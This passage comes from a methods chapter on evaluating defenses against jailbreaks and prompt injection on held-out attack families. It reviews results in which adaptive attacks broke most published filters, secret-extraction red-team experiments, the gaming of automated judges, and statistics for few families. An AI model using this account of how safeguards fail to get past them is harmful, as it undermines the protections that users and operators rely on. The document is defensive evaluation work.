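| PIShield | 13.4% | 99.2% | 0.14 |

The example also shows the weakness of relying on dates. Szczepaniak and colleagues cite a 2024 report of a similar delayed attack on Google's Gemini, and the paper introducing Prompt Guard 2 appeared in 2025. Prompt Guard 2's developers could have known about the method even if they didn't train on it.

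### Leaving out whole datasets

Detectors of malicious prompts are usually trained on a mixture of public datasets. A standard evaluation sets aside a random part of the mixture for testing, so every test prompt comes from a dataset also used in training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results.

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, while the rest included harmless emails and questions. The main detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt.

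In the leave-one-dataset-out method, the tester trains the probe on every dataset but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two password datasets with the same instructions to the model, which left 17 rounds. Fomin compared this method with five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the mixed prompts into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four.

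The metric was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
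| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the two figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. For Llama, the probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% with datasets held out. The loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on the mixed dataset jayavibhav fell from 94.5% on its official test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out, while accuracy on safeguard, also mixed, fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

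Part of the AUC gap may come from how the scores were pooled. The held-out AUC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may not share a scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A probe could therefore rank prompts well within each dataset and still lower the pooled AUC. Pooling doesn't affect the accuracy losses on individual datasets, but those depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5.

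One explanation for the gap is that the probes learned to recognize datasets. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, using features extracted from Llama's internal activations. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognized one of them could classify its prompts correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt still had an average gap of 12.5 points.

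Fomin then tried seven fixes. The figures show how each changed the aggregate held-out result, in percentage points:

- training the detector so that a second classifier could not identify the dataset: +0.4, with unstable results on individual datasets;
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset: −1.75;
- giving prompts from small datasets more weight, by two formulas: −1.0 and −0.5;
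- balancing the attack categories: −0.8;
- balancing malicious and harmless prompts: 0.0 within each dataset and −0.1 overall;
- switching off 22 dataset-dependent features, on Gemma only: +0.7.

Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identified datasets also seem to have carried information about attacks. This would explain why it was hard to remove one without damaging the other. Fomin doesn't claim to have found the cause of the gap, and switching off 14 dataset-dependent features in Llama barely changed the AUC.

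A further experiment removed whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category were similar and training on one had helped the probe recognize the other. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.8% on jailbreaks, and from 62.3% to 61.6% on prompt injections hidden in outside content. As with the privilege-escalation patterns, the result for harmful requests depended heavily on whether similar examples stayed in training.

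### Why a held-out dataset is not a held-out operator

Several of the datasets Fomin used contain role-play jailbreaks. Holding out one of these datasets removes its topics, formatting and style from training, but the probe still trains on role play from the others. A high score on the held-out dataset therefore doesn't show that the probe can handle a new operator. A low score is also inconclusive, because the probe may have failed on the unfamiliar text rather than on the attack.

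Detection can depend heavily on the text of the held-out dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. The language model also mattered. A probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

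*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on attacks from new sources and, separately, on attacks obfuscated with altered spelling and invisible characters. The two tests ranked the same kinds of filter in opposite order. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that mostly use word and character frequencies, caught 26% of the attacks from new sources and 94% of the obfuscated ones. A filter based on the language model Gemma-2B caught 67% of the attacks from new sources and 56% of the obfuscated ones.

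To separate the two effects, the tester can cross them. Suppose the harmful requests come from sources 1 and 2, and the tester applies operators A and B to both. The filter trains on source 1 under operator A, and the tester then measures it on four sets of fresh attacks:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | Nothing new | New operator |
| Source 2 | New source | Both new |

If the filter does well in the left column but badly in the right, the change of operator explains the failure; if it does well in the top row but badly in the bottom, the change of source does. This design only works when the tester can apply the operators to requests of their own choosing, which most public datasets don't allow because the attacks have already been applied.

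### Leaks and how to check for them

If the same harmful request appears in training under one operator and in the test under another, the filter may recognize the request itself and appear to cover the new operator. No request in the test group should appear in training in any form, which the tester can check by comparing the identifiers from step 2. Shire and Kim prevented this leak by placing every paraphrase and obfuscated descendant of a source example in the same split. If a collection has no identifiers, the tester can write some fresh requests, apply the held-out operator to them, and see whether detection falls.

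Training and test sets built from separate source examples can still share the same attack operators. Shire and Kim tested their detectors on three kinds of character-level obfuscation, and the best two detectors caught about 99% of the attacks. They acknowledge that all three kinds also appeared in training, so the result covers only known operators on new inputs, which is the lowest grade of novelty.

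Templates can leak as well. Many attack collections insert different requests into the same surrounding text, and two families may share some of that text. The tester can delete the request from each attack and search the training data for long passages that match what remains. The tester can also train a crude filter that only counts words, leaving f out of its training data. If the filter still catches f almost as well as the real defense does, shared wording may explain the result.

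Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. Majhi and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of their prompts, which finds identical texts but misses a copy with one extra space. For newly generated test prompts, Shire and Kim measured the overlap in short character sequences, with a similarity cutoff of 0.90. This catches small edits but can miss a thorough paraphrase. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, can catch more paraphrases. Fomin used embeddings to audit the 18 datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When one dataset is held out, the copies stay in training and make the result look better, so Fomin expects removing them to widen the gap.

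It also helps to sort the test attacks by their similarity to the nearest training attack and report H separately for the most similar and least similar halves. Hawkins and colleagues made reworded copies of their prompts to add variety, translating them into Spanish and back and replacing words with synonyms. If software labels such copies separately, an original and its copy can end up in different families, with one in training and the other in the test. Each copy should get the same label as its original.

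Developers can also tune on the test family without training on it. For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin chose which layer of the language model to read by comparing accuracy on the held-out datasets. This choice can matter, since held-out accuracy on Llama ranged from about 72% to 82% across the settings tested. The reported scores for Gemma and Qwen may be somewhat too high, so the true gap may be larger.

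To avoid tuning the defense on the held-out family f, the developer can choose settings with a second round of holding out. With six families, the developer removes f, then removes each of the other five in turn to compare settings, and tests on f only after choosing one. Doing this for every choice of f takes 30 training runs per setting. To check for tuning on f, someone other than the developer can hold the attacks in f and log every time anyone runs them. If the log shows more than one run before the defense is frozen, f may have influenced the defense.

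The last leak comes from the language model underneath the defense, because the huge collection of text used to pretrain it may include the attack. Leaving a family out of the filter's training doesn't remove it from that collection. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, a year after AdvBench, so it may have been pretrained on AdvBench prompts, or discussions of them, before Fomin held the dataset out. BERT dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so it can't have been pretrained on the many jailbreaks in the study by Hawkins and colleagues that mention ChatGPT by name.

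Comparing dates is the simplest check. If the model's training data ends before anyone published the attack, the model is unlikely to have seen it. Otherwise, the tester can give the model the first half of a published attack prompt and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A failure to complete the prompt doesn't rule out exposure, because a model can learn how an attack works without memorizing any example. Writing new attacks from the same family and comparing their detection rate with that of the published ones can reveal memorized examples, but not whether the model already knew the method. If the dates leave the question open, the tester can say that the family was absent from the defense's training, but not that the whole system had never seen it.

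## How to measure protection on a held-out family

After retraining the defense without family f, the tester attacks it with f and measures H. Using too weak an attack is the main way to wrongly reject the extrapolation null.

### Attacks that fail without a defense

Suppose 3 of 100 attacks from f succeed against the undefended model and none of 100 succeeds against the filtered model. The tester can't reject the null hypothesis that the filter gives no gain. If the filter had no effect, each of the three successes would have been equally likely to occur against either model, so all three would occur against the undefended one with probability 1/8. Even a perfect filter could lower the success rate by only three percentage points here, so the test gives almost no evidence of how the filter would do against someone who used f well.

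Running more attacks can make up for a low baseline success rate, but the number needed rises steeply as the rate falls. If a filter cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, about 30 attempts with the filter and 30 without it give the tester an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. If it cuts the rate from 3% to 1.5%, the tester needs about 1,200 of each.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the text it reads. The benchmark's own static attack never succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but an automated search that revised its attacks in response to the agent's behavior succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The static attack also scored 0% with each of seven defenses, so a developer who relied on it could have credited any of them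 with perfect protection.

A tester can guard against this by setting a minimum for U in advance, say 30%. If a family falls below it, the tester either strengthens the attack or reports that the family gave no usable result. This decision should depend on U alone, because a tester who drops families after seeing H could discard the ones on which the defense did badly. A family that stays below the minimum despite serious effort may simply not threaten this model, which is not evidence that the defense works.

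### The binarization test

An attack that works well on the undefended model may still be too weak for the defended one. Normally the tester can't detect this, because nobody knows whether a successful input exists. Zimmermann and colleagues get around the problem with their binarization test, which alters the defended classifier so that a successful input certainly exists. For one photograph and a stated limit on the noise, it works as follows:

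1. Make copies of the photograph with random noise well inside the limit, and one or more copies with noise exactly at the limit.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the defended classifier up to its last layer, and record the numbers that reach that layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the mildly noisy copies and another label to the copies at the limit. If it can't sort them all correctly, skip this photograph.
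4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the classifier. Each copy at the limit is now a known adversarial example, since it stays within the permitted noise but gets a different label from the original.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation on this altered classifier and record whether it finds any such example.
6. Let a purely random search make about as many tries, and record whether it succeeds.

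The test score is the share of photographs on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The altered classifier differs from the real defense only in its last layer, so it should obstruct an attack in much the same way. If the attack can't find an adversarial example that is known to exist, its failure against the real defense is no evidence that the defense works.

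The random search measures how hard the test is. More mildly noisy copies make it harder, and more copies at the limit make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack scores close to 100%. An attack that never reaches that score fails the test. If the random search scores nearly as well at the same difficulty, the attack's high score is weak evidence that the attack is effective.

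When a defense uses a detector, an attack must pass two versions of the test, because it has to both fool the classifier and escape detection. In the regular version, the planted examples are ones the detector doesn't flag. However, the detector may flag very little in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find planted examples that the detector does flag.

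The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen image defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For the first, the original attack found a planted example on only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let part of the network change during the attack. With that error fixed and 75 search steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 60% to at most 1%. The second defense used a detector, which the original attack did not target. Attacking both the classifier and the detector cut accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

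Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. One had a working attack but gave it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, so the attack corrected some of the classifier's existing mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the altered classifier labels every image correctly before the attack. In the other case the test was too easy, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. An attack that fails the test can still count against a defense, since four of the improved attacks broke their defenses while scoring below the pass mark.

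For a held-out family, the planted example must be one that f's operators can produce. For a family of rotations, the tester would sample rotations instead of noise, both inside the permitted range and at its edge. Text filters need a different construction, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of unusual defenses to write their own tests. One option is to modify a copy of the filter so that it misses some inputs f's operators can produce, then check whether the attacker's search finds those inputs more often than random attempts do.

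### Unseen families and adaptive attackers

An attacker can use a family that is new to a defense without having studied that defense, or can study the defense closely and still use a family from its training. The table gives the claim that a good result would support in each case.

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Family included in training | The defense stops prepared attacks of a known kind | The defense withstands an attacker who studies it but keeps to a known kind of attack |
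| Family held out | Protection carries over to a new kind of attack from people who haven't studied the defense | Protection carries over to a new kind of attack even when the attacker designs it for this defense |

A static test on a held-out family is worth running because it takes little effort and many real attackers only copy what they find online. If the defense fails this test, no adaptive attack is needed to show that it doesn't cover the family. But a developer who claims that a defense covers new attacks in general needs a good result from an adaptive test on a held-out family (the bottom right cell). Adaptive tests on known families are not enough. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training on images gives meaningful robustness when the developer optimizes the noise afresh during training, but only against the kinds of attack used in that optimization.

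To fill the bottom right cell, the tester has to limit the adaptive search to f's operators. The search that Nasr and colleagues used could try different encodings, languages, file formats and fake system messages. Its successes show that a defense is breakable, but they don't measure H for any one family, so the tester should report an unrestricted search separately.

The tester also has to run a new attack search against each of the three models (the undefended model, the fully trained defense and the held-out version), with the same number of queries each time. If the tester optimizes attacks against the fully trained version and replays them on the held-out one, H reflects only static attacks, not attacks adapted to the held-out version.

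Borrowing an adaptive attack from an earlier paper has the same drawback. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen defenses and found that developers commonly reused attacks that had beaten an older defense without adapting them to the new one. No single attack strategy would have beaten all thirteen. One defense made the classifier's output jump abruptly with tiny changes to the image, so ordinary gradient attacks had no useful direction to follow. An attack that averaged over many small changes reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

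### Adaptive attacks on language-model defenses

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% against most. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the automated search reached 96%. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone and with seven added defenses. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished when not under attack.

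| Defense | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the static attack. Under adaptive attack, MELON's protection gain falls from 30 points to 11. PIGuard's gain hardly changes, at 29 points, but adaptive attacks still succeed in 71% of scenarios. With PIGuard, the agent also completes only 39% of its ordinary tasks, so part of the gain may come from blocking too much.

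The adaptive figures count a scenario as broken if any of up to 800 queries works, so they aren't success rates per attempt. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and measured the share of all submissions that succeeded. With MELON, this share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants eventually beat every challenge in the competition. A tester therefore has to say whether τ refers to the share of scenarios broken or the share of attempts that succeed.

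Success rates from open competitions are also a poor basis for estimating protection gains. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 9% to 24% when the organizers added Prompt Guard 2. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the rise probably reflects differences in who took part and how hard they tried.

A defense that withstands an automated search could still fail against human attackers. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison isn't even, because the humans had many independent tries and the search had one.

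One type of defense did survive an adaptive attacker in a later experiment. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and compared nine configurations, including one with no defense. The attacker, another language model, sent ten prompts per round and revised them after seeing the replies. A leak of all three secrets scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Without a defense, everything leaked within 25 rounds. The other configurations fared as follows when the attacker had up to 500 rounds:

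| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | Score of 0.9 or more at round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Score of 0.9 or more at round 49 |
| Marking user input as data | Score of 0.9 or more at round 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | Score of 0.9 or more at round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | Score of 0.9 or more at round 277 |
| All defenses except the output filter | Highest score 0.1 |
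| Output filter alone | No leaks detected |
| All defenses together | No leaks detected |

The last of the five single defenses to fail had a worst score of only 0.05 after 25 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have made it look nearly sound.

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing pieces of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defenses, for 500 rounds each, and detected no leak. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. A more serious problem is that their scoring also searches for exact matches, so a reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could pass the filter and still score zero. They acknowledge this limitation. The result shows that the filter stops verbatim leaks, but not that the secrets were safe.

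Their conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. With the output filter removed, the remaining defenses together allowed 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, none scoring above 0.1. A single secret adds 0.3 to the score, so no leak contained a complete secret in recognizable form. That was only one run, but the combination did much better than any of the five defenses alone. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, so an independent replication would be welcome.

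### Detectors need a fixed false-positive rate

A detector can lower H by flagging more inputs, including harmless ones. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on jailbreaks to 97% for the smaller one on documents with hidden instructions that changed the model's behavior.

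ProtectAI-v2 caught about 32% of the attacks hidden in documents, a new kind of attack for it, but it also flagged 40% of the harmless documents. A filter that flagged 40% of documents at random would have caught more attacks, so the 32% catch rate doesn't show a gain. The null hypotheses include a false-positive limit to rule out such apparent gains, and testers should compare detectors at the same false-positive rate.

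The tester must set the threshold without using attacks from the held-out family f, as in the leave-one-family-out procedure. A tester who had seen the scores of those attacks could easily put the threshold just below them.

The harmless inputs used to set the threshold should also resemble those the detector will receive in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that read a language model's internal activity. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. Depending on the language model, a detector called MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Sampling error from the 200 Dolly prompts could explain a rate of only up to about 9%.

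The extra false positives had made detection look better. With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families on Llama-2. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate on fresh prompts fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and average detection fell to 57.0%. A tester should therefore report H with both the false-positive rate the threshold was meant to achieve and the rate measured on the final harmless data.

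### How ranking scores hide missed attacks

The AUC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but it averages over false-positive rates that no service would tolerate. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 8%. The AUC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

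On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for jailbreaks that add an adversarial suffix to a request, yet it caught only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore determine whether a defense appears to cover a family. When detection changes this steeply, the tester should report it at several false-positive rates.

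A stricter limit makes the difference larger. Averaged over the twelve families on Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.962 but caught only 74% of attacks at the 5% setting and 17% at the 1% setting. No other internal detector caught more than 42% on average at the 1% setting.

An average detection rate can hide a defense's failure on one family, even at a fixed false-positive rate. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues added suffix attacks to the bank and reset the threshold, detection of the suffix family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. Adding one family to a defense can weaken it against others, which is a reason to report U, S and H separately for each family.

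A detector can also rank attacks well but have its threshold in the wrong place, so its AUC can be high even though it misses many attacks in use. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, to judge whether documents contained hidden instructions. It had an AUC of 0.909 but missed 80.5% of the attacks that tried to change the model's behavior. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, although its threshold was supposed to allow 1%. The threshold had been set on standalone prompts, and setting it on harmless documents instead could have caught more attacks within the same limit.

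Calibration error can hide misses too. It measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from the true frequencies. One of Biswas's tests had 60 attacks among 838 documents. A detector that gave every document a zero probability of attack would miss all 60 attacks but have an overall calibration error of only 7%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had an overall error of 6% in that test and an error of 91% on the attacks alone.

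Biswas also stresses that the detectors gave the attacks they missed, on average, at least a 99% probability of being harmless. This is less informative than it sounds, because a detector misses an attack only when the probability of harm it assigns is below its threshold. The three released detectors all had thresholds below 0.03, so the average could not have been lower than 97%.

### Errors by automated judges

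For chatbots, U, S and H also depend on the judge, usually another model, that decides whether an answer is harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One dataset contained 330 answers that weren't outright refusals, 73 of which people had labeled as successful jailbreaks. Of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge classified as successes, only 64.7% were successes according to the human labels. The best judge, JADES, misclassified 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes.

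Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge recognized about 75% of real successes and counted about 12% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a true drop in attack success from 60% to 10% would be measured as a drop from 50% to 18%, or 32 points instead of 50. A family that truly succeeds 3% of the time would appear to succeed 14% of the time, mostly because of failures counted as successes. These rates come from answers that were hard to judge, so a sample with many plain refusals would probably produce fewer false successes.

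If the judge makes errors at the same rates under every version of the defense, both gains shrink by the same factor, so retention stays the same. These errors can still affect the test of the worst-case null, because it compares H itself with τ. Error rates may also differ between versions, for instance if one makes the chatbot refuse outright and another makes it give vague answers that the judge mislabels more often.

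An adaptive attack may also learn to fool the judge instead of the defense. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues found that the attacker raised its score just by repeating a phrase many times, so they checked all their attacks by hand. When there are too many to check, the tester can have people label a random sample of answers from each of U, S and H, without knowing which version of the defense produced each one, and use the labels to correct the three rates.

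## How to test the null with few attack families

In the invented table, the filter lowers attack success on held-out families by an average of 26.2 points. Before rejecting any null hypothesis, the tester needs to know how much that average could vary across repeats of the study. This depends on whether the repeats would use new prompts or new families.

### Counting families instead of prompts

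Suppose the tester ran 200 attacks per family against the undefended model and 200 per family against the held-out version of the filter, or 1,200 on each side. If all the attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain would be about 26.2 ± 3.8 points. The 3.8-point margin is roughly how much the result would vary with new prompts from the same six families.

A developer who claims coverage of new families needs to know how much the mean gain might change with six other families. The gains in the table range from 4 to 50 points, so another six could easily have a very different mean. To account for this, the tester treats the six gains as the data and calculates their standard deviation, which is 22.6 points. The standard error is then 22.6 / √6, or 9.2. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% t-interval is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval for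 the mean gain runs from about 2.5 to 49.9 points.

Running unlimited prompts per family would shrink the margin of error only from 23.7 points to about 23. Testing twelve families would reduce it to about 14, if the spread of gains stayed the same.

Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for its effect. If results within a group have correlation r and each group has n results, the variance of the mean is 1 + r(n − 1) times what it would be for independent results. In the invented table, the variance is about 22 times the pooled figure. With 200 prompts per family, that corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11. The 1,200 attempts on each side therefore provide as much information about new families as about 54 independent attempts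 would.

Real evaluations show errors of similar size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions made standard errors up to three times as large. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental-health patients, treating 28,800 generated answers as interchangeable would have made standard errors four to seven times too small.

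The narrow interval is still right for a narrower claim. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that whether to adjust for groups depends on how the sample was drawn, and in particular on whether the population contains groups missing from the sample. They simulated a population of 100 groups and drew a random sample that included members of every group. The standard error adjusted for groups was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004, but the ordinary one was correct because no group was missing. Similarly, a developer who claims only that the filter reduces attacks from these six named families can use an interval of about ±3.7 points, which treats the families as fixed.

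When the test counts families, the result depends even more on where the boundaries between them are drawn. Suppose the developer splits families A, C and F into two each, and both halves keep the original family's gain. The table now has nine families and the mean gain rises from 26.2 to 33 points, so the evidence looks stronger although nobody has run a new attack. Keeping closely related attacks in one family prevents this.

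*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how few units a study may have. Sadhu and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model's internal activity to detect whether a text breaks a rule. When they held out each of eleven datasets in turn, the detector's average AUC was 0.728, against 0.557 for randomly chosen directions in the model's activity. But the datasets belonged to two broad groups, regulatory compliance and general safety, and the AUC fell to 0.55 with one group held out and 0.48 with the other, both about chance. The study therefore has eleven units for a claim about new datasets but only two for a claim about new groups.

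### The sign-flip test

With six families, the tester can test the no-gain null without assuming that gains follow a bell curve. If the filter makes no difference, a gain of 8 points in some family should be as likely as a loss of 8. The test works as follows:

1. Calculate the held-out gain U − H for each family and take the mean.
2. Reverse the signs of the gains in every possible combination. Six families have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the one that changes nothing.
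3. Calculate the mean for each combination.
4. Find the share of the 64 means that are at least as large as the real one. This is the one-sided p-value.

All six gains in the table are positive, so flipping the sign of any of them lowers the mean. Of the 64 possible sign combinations, only the original has a mean as high as 26.2 points, so the p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. The tester rejects the null hypothesis of no gain at the 5% level.

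*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) illustrates the same test with changes in household outcomes after a new policy. If the changes are independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, the test keeps its stated error rate for any number of households. Statisticians call the test exact because it doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation.

The plausibility of symmetry for a filter depends on which null is being tested. If the filter has no effect on any family, U and H estimate the same rate from the same number of attempts, so positive and negative gains are equally likely. Rejecting this strict null supports only the claim that the filter affects at least one family. The null mean(U − H) ≤ 0 also allows the filter to help with some families and hurt with others. The test then requires the true gains to be symmetric across the population of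 families, and six values are too few to check that.

The assumption is most doubtful for retention. Suppose the filter exceeds the required retention by 5 points in nine families out of ten, but loses almost all its protection in the tenth and falls 45 points short. The average margin is zero, so the null of insufficient retention is true. Six randomly chosen families would all come from the well-covered group about 53% of the time, and the test would then reject the null with p = 1/64. An ordinary t-test, or any other calculation on those six families, would also miss the failure because none of them has it.

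With K families, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2ᴷ, which is 0.0625 for four families and 0.031 for five. A study with four families can't reject the no-gain null at the 5% level, even if the filter stops every attack. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the two-sided version, which counts large losses as well as large gains and needs at least six groups to reject at the 5% level.

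The result for the table is also fragile. The gains for D and E are only 4 and 5 points, and with 200 prompts on each side, sampling error alone could have made them negative. If they had been −4 and −5, five of the 64 means would have been at least as large as the observed mean. The p-value would then have been 0.078, too high to reject the null.

### Testing retention and the worst family

To test retention, the tester applies the same procedure to (U − H) − ρ(U − S). With ρ = 0.8, the six values are 6.0, −28.8, −4.6, −25.6, −34.2 and −3.8, with a mean of −15.2 points. Only family A exceeds the requirement. Of the 64 combinations, 61 give a mean at least this large, so the p-value is 0.95 and the tester does not reject the null. With ρ = 0.5, the p-value is exactly 0.5.

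The tester can also lower ρ until the test rejects the null, which happens at about 0.11. The estimated retention was 0.51, but this test supports only the claim that the filter keeps more than about a tenth of its protection on new families. Reporting both numbers would be better than "not significant at ρ = 0.8".

The worst-case null with τ = 20% concerns only the tested families, so the tester can use the prompts within each family as the sample. For family A, 20 of 200 attacks succeeded. If the true rate were 20%, 20 or fewer successes would occur in less than one in a thousand studies, so the tester can conclude that A is below the threshold. For F, 40 of 200 attacks succeeded, which is exactly 20%, and the other four families had higher rates, so the tester cannot reject the worst-case null.

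The claim covers every tested family, so all six tests must reject. If each does so at the 5% level, no further correction for multiple testing is needed. When the claim is false, at least one family is at or above the threshold, and the test for that family wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic for a different purpose. It tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from one of several known attack methods, and concludes that the method is new only if the prompts fit none of them. The more familiar Bonferroni correction rejects as soon as one test gives strong enough evidence, so it would raise a false alarm over prompts from method 1 because they look nothing like method 2.

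Requiring every test to reject makes the claim hard to establish. If each of six independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting that its family is below the threshold, all six will do so only about 26% of the time. For an 80% chance that all six do, each test needs about a 96% chance, and using more prompts per family helps reach that level.

### When no family gets through

A defense may do so well that no tested family is breached, meaning that H stays below τ for all of them. Suppose a share q of all families could breach it. If the tester draws n families at random, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

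q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Families tested | Smallest possible one-sided sign-flip p-value | Share of families that could still breach the defense |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 14% |
| 59 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ | 5% |

Even if none of six tested families breaches the defense, more than a third of all families could still do so. To lower that figure to 5%, the tester needs 59 families with no breaches. This assumes the tester knows for certain that none of the 59 breaches the defense, but each H is an estimate.

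*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, by leaving out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard caught 99.9% of the attacks from one family and all of those from the other three, with no false positives. Each test set had about 1,000 attacks, so the miss rates on these four families are known precisely. But with only four families, the first row of the table applies, so up to 53% of new families could still get through, and the sign-flip test couldn't reach the 5% significance level. The attacks in all four families also have the same goal, so another evaluator might count them as one family.

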